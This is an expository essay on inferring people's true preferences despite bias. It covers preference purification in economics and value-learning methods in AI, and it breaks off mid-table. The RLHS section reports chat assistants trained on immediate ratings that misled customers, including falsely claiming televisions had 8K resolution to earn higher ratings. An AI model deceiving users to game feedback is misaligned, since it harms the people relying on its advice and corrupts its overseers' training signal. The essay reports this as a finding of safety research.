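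SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how pleasant the cake would be. He also knows that moving the cake to the front doesn't make it any better. If his reasoning favoured the fruit, he would have the self-control to take it wherever it was placed.

But suppose his reasoning doesn't favour either option. He knows how healthy and how pleasant each one is, but has no formula for trading health against pleasure. Greater intelligence would help him apply such a formula if one existed, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that one must exist.

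SuperReasoner still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front. If he follows it, he may take the cake on Monday and the fruit on Tuesday. He has made no mistake about the facts, broken no rule of logic and shown no lack of self-control. So the director can't discover Joe's true preference by asking what he would choose without errors, because even that choice depends on how she arranges the counter.

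We could require a rational person to rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to make up a ranking wherever his reasons didn't determine one, and he might do so arbitrarily. Even if the director could find out that he had ranked fruit first, she would learn very little about Joe, who has no settled preference.

The example shows that an economist can't infer an error merely because someone's choices change with the display. She needs separate evidence that something went wrong. The example doesn't show that real customers are like SuperReasoner, since some may not notice the fruit and others may have resolved that morning to avoid cake.

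Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner agent can be found in the slow, reflective thinking that some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. They argue that reflective thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself. They also cite Kahneman's point that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones.

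### Correcting attitudes to risk

Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker developed a mathematical form of purification for risky choices. Their example is a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but his answers conflict with expected utility theory, which ranks options by the average value he can expect from them.

The Allais paradox, a famous set of gambles, shows how their method works. Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. In the table, winning nothing has a value of 0, $500,000 a value of 1 and $2.5 million a value of 1.2. These values, and the weights in the last column, are invented.

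| Gamble | Chance of $2.5 million | Chance of $500,000 | Expected utility | Value with weighted chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1.01 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 0.12 | 0.228 |

Expected utility theory cannot fit both preferences, whatever values are assigned to the prizes. If the larger prize has value b, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1b, and so 0.11 > 0.1b. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.1b > 0.11.

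Cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose, can fit both preferences because it replaces each probability p with a weight w(p). A gamble's value is then w(chance of at least $500,000) × 1 + w(chance of $2.5 million) × 0.2. The last column uses weights of 1 for certainty, 0.91 for 99 per cent, 0.20 for 11 per cent and 0.19 for 10 per cent. The drop from certainty to 99 per cent therefore lowers the weight nine times as much as the drop from 11 to 10 per cent.

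Bleichrodt and his co-authors first estimate the weights and values that best explain the patient's answers. They then replace the weights with the true probabilities and recommend whatever has the highest expected utility. In the example, they would keep the preference for Gamble 4 and reverse the preference for Gamble 1.

Infante and colleagues ask what error the patient made. He behaved as if he had the probabilities wrong, but he had just read them in the survey. If asked the chance of an outcome listed as 1 per cent likely, he would presumably say 1 per cent. Perhaps he cares about certainty for its own sake. The method can count this preference as an error only by assuming that expected utility theory is the right standard for him.

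Even someone who accepts that standard may not know which preference to change. Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, was himself drawn to the usual choices. After redescribing the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He believed he had corrected an error. Someone else could have thought just as carefully and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 instead.

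### Replies on behalf of purification

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questioned the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. "Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory. Hausman's version of Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can conclude that health matters more to Joe than sweets do, without supposing that an inner agent has weighed the two.

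In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied that Joe's regret also depends on context. In front of the mirror, when he isn't hungry, he wishes he had eaten fruit. But if he couldn't have afforded the cake, he might have regretted having the fruit while he was still in the cafeteria. Joe values small pleasures and spontaneity as well as health, and he balances them differently in different places. His view of which place brings out his true self might also depend on where he was asked.

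Joe's regret still seems to be some evidence that choosing the cake was a mistake. If he rejected that choice in every context except at the counter, it would be natural to suspect that being at the counter had distorted his judgment. But to turn this into a rule, we would have to count contexts, which is as hard as counting idealized selves.

Hausman also suggested asking people for their preferences in unbiased conditions. Infante and colleagues replied by pointing to preference reversal, in which people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. Neither choosing nor pricing is obviously biased, so experimenters can't tell which reveals the true preference.

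Hausman's later position is more limited. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) compares two choices. Gertrude, in *Hamlet*, drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. Once we correct her belief, her choice is a mistake by her own preferences. Hausman's friend Mary, who is close to diabetic, takes a second helping of chocolate mousse, knowing what is in it, and regrets it the next morning. She may be a disciplined person who slipped or an epicure who feels guilty. Hausman no longer thinks that policymakers should look for a hidden preference that would settle which she is.

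He defends some nudges on other grounds. Rules of thumb about what is prudent, such as saving for retirement and eating healthily, hold for most people though not for everyone. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at the front will probably help many customers and do little harm to the rest. The policy is sensible, but it relies on a general view of what is good for people, whereas Thaler and Sunstein had hoped to rely on each person's own judgement.

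The philosopher Lukas Beck gives a different reply, which appeals to structural rationality. Thoma (2026) also discusses this appeal in *The precision fallacy*. On a procedural view, a preference is rational if it results from the right kind of reasoning, so purified preferences seem to need an inner reasoner to produce them. On a structural view, a person is rational if her attitudes fit together, however she came by them. Beck avoids the need for an inner reasoner by defining a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes fit together and otherwise stayed as close as possible to her actual ones.

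Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes this requires him to choose fruit today, but intends to choose cake. His attitudes conflict, and we can see this without knowing anything about how his mind works. If he intended to choose fruit instead, they would be consistent.

But they would also fit together if he gave up his intention to stay healthy. Either change affects only one intention, so closeness to his actual attitudes may not decide between them. Beck would decide by appealing to the widely shared view that health is usually good for people. He can do this because he follows Hausman in treating preferences as evidence of welfare, which other evidence can supplement. A subjectivist can't, because she holds that Joe's own attitudes determine what is good for him. So Beck shows how to define purified preferences without an inner agent, but his definition doesn't always pick out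 a single set of them.

Another option is to accept that true preferences can depend on context. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that economists who accept this can still use true preferences as a standard, but should find out why a particular choice depends on context, since the reason determines whether they may correct it. For example, if Joe took the cake because he never saw the fruit behind it, the director has a reason to discount his choice. If he saw both and the smell of the cake made its pleasures matter more to him, she may have no reason to. To tell these cases apart, she needs much more than a record of what he bought.

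### When there is no precise preference to find

Thoma grants purifiers that people ought to have the consistent preferences that expected utility theory requires, but she still thinks purification often fails. People's attitudes are often fuzzy (vague or indeterminate). In one of her examples, someone compares three flats and always prefers the one that is better in more respects.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
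|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

She prefers D to C because it is better on size and commute, E to D because it is better on size and nature, and C to E because it is better on commute and nature. An estate agent who charged a fee for each change could therefore keep taking her money.

Thoma accepts that this person has a good reason to settle on a consistent ranking. But the person may never have decided how much extra commuting a larger room is worth, in which case her present attitudes don't determine which ranking it should be. Economists commit what Thoma calls the precision fallacy if they infer that they can already measure her welfare precisely because she ought to have precise preferences.

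Calling her indifferent between the flats wouldn't help, much as calling the careers in teaching and law equally good didn't. As Thoma notes, expected utility theory would still require an exact size at which a larger flat in D's building becomes better than C, and her desires may not determine that size.

A single desire can be vague too. Suppose someone wants a tasteful flat, and we replace the fixtures in her tacky one individually, starting with an ornate gold door handle. No single replacement seems to make the flat tasteful, so she is indifferent between each version and the next, yet she clearly prefers the last to the first. Her attitude to risk may also be vague. If she makes the usual choices in the Allais paradox, she could become consistent by taking more risk or less, and there may be no fact about which would better reflect her preferences.

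Economists could interview people and ask them to make up their minds, as Bleichrodt and his co-authors suggest. Thoma points out that this would be impractical for large populations and would make purification models unnecessary. If a person made her preferences consistent by choosing arbitrarily while her underlying desires stayed vague, her welfare might still be indeterminate.

Thoma's argument applies only where people's preferences are fuzzy, and she doesn't claim that fuzziness explains every inconsistency. Someone who misread a tariff or didn't know how much electricity a bulb used may have had definite preferences. But where preferences are fuzzy, an economist who reports a precise figure has to supply the missing precision, and Thoma suspects that the economist's own values affect the result. For example, writers on nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier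 option, and the method of Bleichrodt and his co-authors favours neutrality towards risk.

She sees two honest alternatives. Economists could use a method such as Bernheim and Rangel's, which leaves some options unranked but can still support recommendations about default pension plans. Or they could openly use values other than people's own to complete the ranking, subject to democratic control, though they would then no longer be measuring only what is good for people by those people's own standards.

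The doctor with an unconscious patient has to choose a treatment, so she can't leave the options unranked. Infante and colleagues allow that she might reasonably adjust the patient's survey answers to fit expected utility theory, which they call regularizing the data. They compare her to an economist whose model of unemployment gives every worker one home. The economist has to assign an address to people who have two homes or none, but he needn't believe he has discovered where they really live. Similarly, the doctor can use the adjusted answers to choose a treatment without telling the patient's family that those answers reveal what he truly wanted.

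## How value learners correct for false beliefs and bias

AI researchers have designed value learners that correct people's choices much as Bleichrodt and his co-authors would correct the unconscious patient's survey answers. These systems usually learn from behavior instead of surveys, and they can allow for false beliefs and temptation as well as distorted probabilities. The method has four steps.

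1. Write a model of a chooser who has beliefs, utilities (numbers for how much she values each outcome) and particular biases.
2. Watch what a person does, and infer her beliefs, utilities and biases together.
3. Keep the utilities and set the rest aside.
4. Work out what would best satisfy those utilities, using more accurate beliefs and none of the biases.

The last two steps describe an idealized self that a computer can simulate. Like Harsanyi's definition, they list the features this self must have, and they carry over the person's own wants. Harsanyi could assume that the person has wants to idealize, but a value learner has to find them in the first two steps. In practice, the learner takes her values to be whatever its model doesn't explain as a false belief or a bias.

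### Inferring a weakness for doughnuts

In 2016, Evans and colleagues worked out the first two steps in detail. The person in their model follows the standard noisy rule, with α setting the level of noise, but her expected utility can rest on false beliefs, and she discounts delayed rewards. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steeply she discounts.

She also has to predict her own later choices, because the value of taking a road depends on what she will do along it. A naive chooser expects to keep weighing her options as she weighs them now. A sophisticated chooser knows that she will weigh them afresh at every step, and that whatever is closest will then count at its full value. Two people can have the same tastes and the same k, as Alice and Beth do, but differ in whether they are naive or sophisticated.

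An example with invented numbers shows why they take different routes. Suppose both women value the vegetarian café at 27 and a doughnut at 10, k is 1, and there is no random noise. One doughnut shop is three minutes away. The short road to the café takes six minutes and passes a second doughnut shop after four. The long road takes eight minutes and passes neither shop.

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second shop |
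|---|---|---|
| Doughnut from the first shop | 10/4 = 2.5 | |
| Doughnut from the second shop | 10/5 = 2 | 10/1 = 10 |
| Café by the short road | 27/7 ≈ 3.9 | 27/3 = 9 |
| Café by the long road | 27/9 = 3 | |

Alice is naive, so she takes the short road, expecting to reach the café. At the door of the second shop, the doughnut is worth 10 to her and the café only 9, so she goes in. Beth foresees that she would do the same on the short road and end up with a doughnut worth 2, so she takes the long road, which is worth 3.

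A value learner has to work backwards from Alice's walk to her tastes. If it knows that Alice is naive, that k is 1 and that a doughnut is worth 10, it can work out limits on the value of the café. She walked away from the first shop, so the café must be worth more than 17.5, and she gave in at the second, so it must be worth less than 30. If k were 0.5, the limits would be 16 and 20. If k were below about 0.17, no value for the café would explain her walk. The learner therefore can't estimate her tastes first and her bias afterwards. Evans and colleagues used Bayes's rule to assign a probability to each combination of beliefs, utilities, noise, discounting and type of chooser.

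Several combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases can remain plausible. Alice may also have walked the way she did because she chooses almost at random. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have gone that way because she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open.

More observations can help, even if most of them seem to support the wrong conclusion. In one test, Evans and colleagues gave their model three walks by the same person, who ended up with doughnuts twice and took the long road to the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. Temptation could explain the doughnuts, but a preference for doughnuts would not explain why she had gone out of her way to avoid them. A version of the model without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the long walk as noise.

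A probability of 0.59 is still not much better than even. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a system that acted on this one would be wrong about the person's preference about four times in ten. The figure also depends on how random the model assumes behaviour to be. It rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high levels of randomness.

### Comparing the model with human judges

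The walkers were hypothetical and couldn't be asked about their preferences, so Evans and colleagues tested whether people would draw similar conclusions from the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's, after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations of the route. People who saw Alice's route gave the highest rating to the explanation that she had given in to temptation, while people who saw Beth's route gave the highest rating to the explanation that she had avoided it. Both groups gave lower ratings to the explanations that she had wanted a change or a long walk.

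In the second experiment, the judges saw no earlier walks and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs and ordinary preferences. One explanation was that the walker hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop. The model also ranked temptation lower, because it produces such walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as in the example with invented numbers.

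In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks that had produced the figure of 0.59, and 54 per cent of them concluded that the walker preferred the café. This is weak support, because the margin of error was 7 percentage points either way, which makes the result compatible with an even split. The two figures also measure different things, since 0.59 is one model's confidence and 54 per cent is the share of people who reached a conclusion.

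The experiments give some evidence that the model's inferences about temptation resemble people's. They don't show that either the model's or the judges' conclusions about what the walker valued were correct, and Evans and colleagues called for other ways to evaluate such systems.

### Removing temptation or planning around it

Suppose a value learner has correctly inferred that Alice values the café at 27 and a doughnut at 10. The fourth step of the method recommends the short road, because a version of her without temptation would walk straight past the second shop and save two minutes. But if a map application recommends the short road to the actual Alice, she will end up with a doughnut, so a good advisor would send her the long way round.

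Both recommendations correct for the same bias and use the same utilities, but they are based on predictions about different walkers. The first assumes a walker free of temptation, and so commits the conditional fallacy. The second uses accurate beliefs and Alice's utilities to compare what would happen if Alice herself took each road. To make this comparison, the system has to keep its estimate of her bias rather than set it aside as in the third step.

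The right correction depends on who will act. A robot that fetches Alice's lunch can take the short road, because doughnuts don't tempt it. False beliefs are often easier to correct than temptation, since the application can tell someone that the noodle shop is closed.

Both corrections also assume that Alice's undiscounted utilities are her real values. An example in Skalse and Abate's (2024) *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* shows why this assumption needs an argument. Someone can buy a gym membership, which has a utility of −1, and then exercise, which has a utility of −16 and brings a benefit of 30 one step later. With k set to 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her at the start, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

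Without discounting, the plan is worth 13, and she should exercise. At the start she also prefers this plan, but at the gym she no longer does. Skalse and Abate conclude that when a person's preferences change over time in this way, there is no single clear sense in which one policy is better than another. Evans and colleagues in effect choose one by treating the undiscounted numbers as what a person values. That seems reasonable for someone who regrets going home, but her behaviour doesn't show that it is right.

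Skalse and Abate also proved that even a learner with the right model of such a person can't, in general, infer enough about her reward function to identify the best policy. A simple case shows part of the difficulty. A sophisticated chooser with the same utilities foresees that she won't exercise, so she never buys the gym membership, and neither does someone who would get no benefit from exercise. They behave the same way, but only the first would benefit from help getting to the gym and staying there.

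### Learning the bias from data

If a value learner assumes the wrong bias, its correction can make matters worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. She underestimated how long the work would take. But a system that accounts only for temptation may conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night, and might then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

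Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such mistakes by learning the planner from data instead of specifying its biases in advance. Different combinations of planner and reward function can produce the same behaviour, so they first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough, since someone who perfectly maximizes a reward function behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimizes its negative. They therefore also assumed either that the learner already knows what the person values in some situations, or that the person is close to a perfect planner.

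Shah and colleagues tested both versions on twelve kinds of simulated chooser, who moved around small grids in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some gave in to temptation, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some overestimated or underestimated how likely their moves were to succeed. Half also chose with random noise. To score each method, Shah and colleagues applied the third and fourth steps, keeping the inferred reward function and planning perfectly with it. They then measured how much of the greatest possible true reward the plan earned.

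On average, the learner that knew some of the rewards earned 89.5 per cent of the maximum, and the learner that assumed near-perfect planning earned about 86 per cent. Shah and colleagues also tested the same kind of neural network with fixed assumptions about how people choose. It earned 67 per cent when trained to assume perfect choice and about 80 per cent with the standard noisy model.

However, the neural networks were only approximate planners. When the chooser was perfect, an exact planning algorithm that assumed perfection earned 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the learner that knew some rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning biases, but their detailed results support a more limited conclusion.

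| Simulated chooser | Exact planner, assuming perfect choice | Learned planner, some rewards known |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98.1% | 86.9% |
| Naive about temptation | 96.1% | 91.1% |
| Naive about temptation, with noise | 47.7% | 98.5% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 8.7% | 79.2% |
| Average of all twelve | 71.9% | 89.5% |

The exact planner did better with choosers who were biased but not noisy. In these simple grids, a biased chooser often still reached the best square, and given her stopping point, a system could plan its own route there. With noisy choosers, assuming perfect choice did much more damage than planning approximately.

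The method depended heavily on assuming near-perfect planning. Shah and colleagues built this assumption in by first training the network on simulated perfect choosers, and without that step the score fell to 2.6 per cent. This version learned almost nothing about what the chooser wanted, yet it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect chooser's moves on new grids, compared with 62 per cent for the learner that knew some rewards.

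All the choosers in these tests were simulated, and each planned in the same way throughout. Shah and colleagues admit that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks. A student who underestimates how long a paper will take may be very good at predicting how long dinner will take to cook.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person is likely to be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small inaccuracy does. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which inaccuracies the usual models tolerate. They found that a learner that assumes people choose perfectly can't safely be wrong about this in any way. A learner that uses the standard noisy model will still infer a reward function with the right best policies when a person's mistakes don't follow the model's formula, as long as she takes each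 available action at least sometimes and the best ones most often.

This result covers random errors but not biases like the smoker's, because what he does most often is not what he would call best. It also doesn't guarantee that the learner will rank the worse policies correctly. To rank those correctly, the learner can be wrong only about the level of noise. A learner that set α to 2 instead of 1 would infer that the smoker prefers smoking to refusing by 1.1 units instead of 2.2, but it would still rank them in the same order.

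None of the usual models guarantees that a learner will identify the best policies if it has the wrong discount rate or is wrong about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2023) expected a slightly wrong discount rate to give at least a roughly right answer, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that this isn't guaranteed either.

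Suppose, for example, that a person receives 990 whenever she enters a certain square and pays 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, the later payment counts as 990 when she enters, so the two payments cancel out and have no effect on what she does. A learner that assumes this rate therefore can't tell whether they are part of her reward function. But if the true rate is 0.98, the later payment counts as only 980, and entering the square is worth 10 to her. Multiplying both payments by a hundred would make entering worth 1,000, so a learner that gets the rate slightly wrong can miss a very large difference in values.

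Skalse and Abate measured the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the functions rank all policies the same way. They showed that an error in the discount rate, however small, can lead to a difference of about 0.5, which means the two functions are almost unrelated. Small errors about what actions lead to can have the same effect.

This result concerns the worst case. Few people's values are likely to include enormous rewards that almost cancel out, and a learner that ruled out such reward functions might do much better. Skalse and Abate accept this, but point out that the remaining reward functions must include the person's true one. They also leave open whether a similar result holds for the hyperbolic discounting that Evans and colleagues used.

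Some experiments suggest that a more accurate model of bias helps the learner. The survey *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) produced large errors when the learner had the wrong model of a bias, and smaller errors as the model improved.

*Human irrationality* also gives a case in which a bias makes a person's values easier to infer. Two prizes, one worth 4 and the other worth 1, lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't show her preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize she values more.

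### People who are still finding out what they like

The methods described so far treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. But a new subscriber to a film service may watch a few westerns and comedies before she discovers that she prefers thrillers. If the service counts all her choices equally, it will treat her early experiments as evidence of settled tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer about such a person when it sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed them.

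They first assumed only that she learns well, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, falls towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as she does by predicting that she most values whatever she chose last. If enjoyment is measured from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss will exceed hers by at most 1.

But the observer may learn nothing about her other preferences. Suppose she watches only thrillers from the first evening on. She may hate comedies, or she may like them just as much as thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a case like this to prove that no method can reliably recover the rest of her reward function. This matters if the service runs out of thrillers and has to recommend something else.

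The observer can learn more if she chooses noisily. Abdel Sadek and colleagues next assumed that she follows the standard noisy model but acts on estimates of her own enjoyment that gradually approach the truth. The observer can then calculate her values from how often she has chosen each option. If she has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 westerns, and α is 1, it infers that she values thrillers over comedies by the natural logarithm of 60/30, or about 0.7, and comedies over westerns by the natural logarithm of 30/10, or about 1.1. Her early experiments distort these figures, but less so as she watches more films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero if the viewer learns fast enough.

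This approach corrects for a person's ignorance of her own tastes by waiting for her to learn them. The guarantee holds only once she has tried every option, and it is weak for options she rarely chooses. The approach therefore doesn't help with the man who has never tasted pineapple and never will. It also assumes that a person has fixed tastes to discover. If watching thrillers gives her a taste for them that she would never have had otherwise, her choices may settle without revealing anything that was true of her at the start.

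The results are theorems that Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test on people. They leave open whether comparable guarantees hold for some other measures of error. They also concede that the noisy model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

### Judging after seeing the outcome

Developers can correct some errors in a system that learns from ratings by changing when people give the ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a chatbot to produce the answers that people rate most highly. People often rate a conversation as soon as it ends, before they know how the advice will turn out, so a shopping assistant can get a high rating by making a customer too optimistic about her purchase.

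Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and the assistant recommends a television. A separate simulation predicts what she would buy and whether it would have 8K resolution. She, or another language model standing in for her, sees the result and then rates the conversation.

One version of a shopping assistant learned from immediate ratings, and another learned from ratings given after the simulated outcome. A language model played the customer and gave both sets of ratings. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while one trained with simulated outcomes correctly said that none of the options had it.

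Liang and colleagues then tested the two versions on 200 people, telling each of them what requirement the product had to meet. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5, then rated it again after finding out whether anything they had bought met the requirement. They could then keep or return the product, and a return counted as regret. A participant's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid, so someone who spent $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

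| Assistant trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two assistants almost equally at first. Once they knew the outcome, they rated the one trained on immediate ratings much lower, and on average its advice had left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

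The method corrects false expectations, especially those that the assistant encourages. It is a modest version of Sidgwick's forecast, in which a simulation supplies the foresight that the customer lacks. It works only if what the assistant tells the customer does not affect the simulator's predictions about the products. Liang and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate simulator then gives the assistant no reason to mislead people. But its errors can still do harm. For example, if it underestimates how often a brand breaks down, the assistant may learn to recommend that brand.

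The experiment also avoided the hardest part of learning what people value. Liang and colleagues told the participants what they needed, so the researchers could judge whether a purchase succeeded without inferring anyone's preferences. A real customer may not know whether she cares about resolution until she has owned a television for a year.

Showing people an outcome also doesn't tell us how to treat temptation. If Alice is asked to rate the advice to take the short road while she is eating her doughnut, she may be delighted with it, but by that evening she may wish she had gone to the café. She knows how lunch turned out both times, so the designer still has to decide which rating to use.

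## The rational planner that idealized choice presupposes

Suppose Alice is delighted with her doughnut at lunch and regrets it by the evening. The designer can use the rating she would give if she were making no mistake only if he knows which rating is the mistake. Temptation may have clouded her judgement at lunch, or the doughnut may have been worth it and her regret may be misplaced guilt. To decide, he has to separate her values from whatever distorts her choices, which is the problem he hoped to solve by appealing to error-free choice.

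This is the charge that it is circular to find out what people value by asking what they would choose without error. In his comment under the post by crazy88 and a co-author, Yudkowsky describes a similar difficulty in programming a computer to play chess. A philosophy student advises the programmer to have it make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed moves that won't later turn out to be bad. The advice is correct but useless, because the programmer needs a test a computer can carry out, such as whether a line of play ends in a win. Asking what people would choose without error is just as useless until someone supplies a test for error.

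Armstrong and Mindermann measure error by regret, which is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy a person follows. If Alice values the café at 27 and a doughnut at 10, eating the doughnut has a regret of 17. If the values are reversed, the regret is zero. So we can't tell whether she made an error, or how large it was, without already knowing her reward function.

### What a complete record of behaviour leaves open

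Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether more data would solve the problem. They give the learner all the data it could have: the person's whole policy, π, and how the world responds to each of her actions. The learner can then predict everything she will do, so watching her would add no information. Her policy also covers whatever she would say about her own values, since speaking is an action.

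Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. They prove it with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Researchers already knew of milder versions of this problem. Doubling all of a person's rewards doesn't change her behavior, but this is harmless because it doesn't change her ranking of the options either. In other cases, a learner can find out more by watching her in new surroundings, but that doesn't help here because π already includes what she would do in all of them.

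Suppose a woman always picks a doughnut over lunch at the café. The table gives three explanations, with invented values.

| How she chooses | Value of doughnut | Value of café | What she would choose if she were rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks what she values most | 1 | 0 | Doughnut |
| Picks what she values least | −1 | 0 | Café |
| Picks the doughnut whatever she values | 0 | 0 | No preference |

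All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly. Suppose we keep her values but make her choose rationally. The first explanation then implies that we should advise her to have the doughnut, the second implies that we should advise her to go to the café, and the third leaves us with no advice to give. Infante and colleagues criticized economists for assuming a rational agent inside the person. The table shows that even someone who makes that assumption must still specify what the agent wants.

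For any policy π, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs of a planner and a reward function that explain it, which they call degenerate pairs. The first pair has a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The second reverses the sign of every reward and has a planner that picks the action with the lowest. The third gives every action a reward of zero and has a planner that produces π whatever the rewards are.

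A learner can't avoid the problem by playing safe. Suppose each lunch is worth between −1 and 1 to the woman, and the learner has to order for her. Ordering a doughnut risks a regret of 2, the largest possible, because she may value doughnuts at −1 and the café at 1. Ordering from the café carries the same risk. Tossing a coin gives her 0 on average in the worst case, for a regret of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, every policy has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

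This is a worst-case result. Without an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want, a learner has no basis for ruling out that someone always picks the lunch she hates, though most people would dismiss the idea. One learner that Shah and colleagues tested predicted most of a simulated chooser's moves but learned almost nothing about what the chooser wanted.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

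Scientists often have several theories that fit all their data, and prefer the simplest. A learner could do the same with pairs of planners and reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They argue that this measure favours the wrong pairs.

1. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour can be turned into her policy by a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy.
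2. A few short instructions can also turn her policy into any of the degenerate pairs. So these pairs are hardly more complex than the policy.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A reasonable pair, one that agrees with people's judgements about her values and biases, probably contains much more information than her policy does. So it is probably more complex.

Suppose the shortest program for her policy is 1,000,000 bits long, applying a planner takes 50 bits, and building a degenerate pair takes 200. Every pair that fits her policy must be at least 999,950 bits long, and a degenerate pair is at most 1,000,200 bits long. A reasonable pair can therefore be at most 250 bits shorter than a degenerate one, and may be far longer.

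The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that human judgements of rationality are complicated. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A reasonable pair has to include the size of this bias, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some people changed their minds about the Allais gambles after hearing an argument for the other side. So a reasonable pair reflects both the person it describes and the judgements of whoever constructed it.

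The conjecture could be false, since the shortest program for a person's policy might work by calculating what she values and then how she pursues it. Simplicity would still not identify her values. If we reverse the sign of every reward in a reasonable pair and have the planner reverse the signs again before it acts, we get a pair that predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer. The learner could not then tell what she values from its exact opposite.

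Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Complexity depends on the programming language, and a language could have a one-character name for the reasonable pair, but we would have to know which pair was reasonable to design it. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running time, and argue that the degenerate pairs still do well. Another suggestion, that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex, excludes the three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

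The same argument could be made about physics. A physicist could describe the whole history of the universe as its starting condition and have a single law that reads the history out. The usual division into laws and starting conditions may be no simpler by this measure, yet physicists don't conclude that they know nothing about the laws of nature. But the choice matters less in physics, because both descriptions predict the same events. It matters a great deal for a value learner, which keeps the reward function and replaces the planner. Two pairs of planner and reward function that agree about everything a person does can then give opposite advice.

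### Beliefs and desires

False beliefs raise the same problem. Suppose the woman with the glass of bleach is standing next to a tap that she knows supplies water, and she drinks from the glass.

| What she thinks is in the glass | What she wants to drink | How she chooses | What she would choose without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Water | Picks what she wants | The tap |
| Bleach | Bleach | Picks what she wants | The glass |
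| Water | Bleach | Avoids what she wants | The glass |

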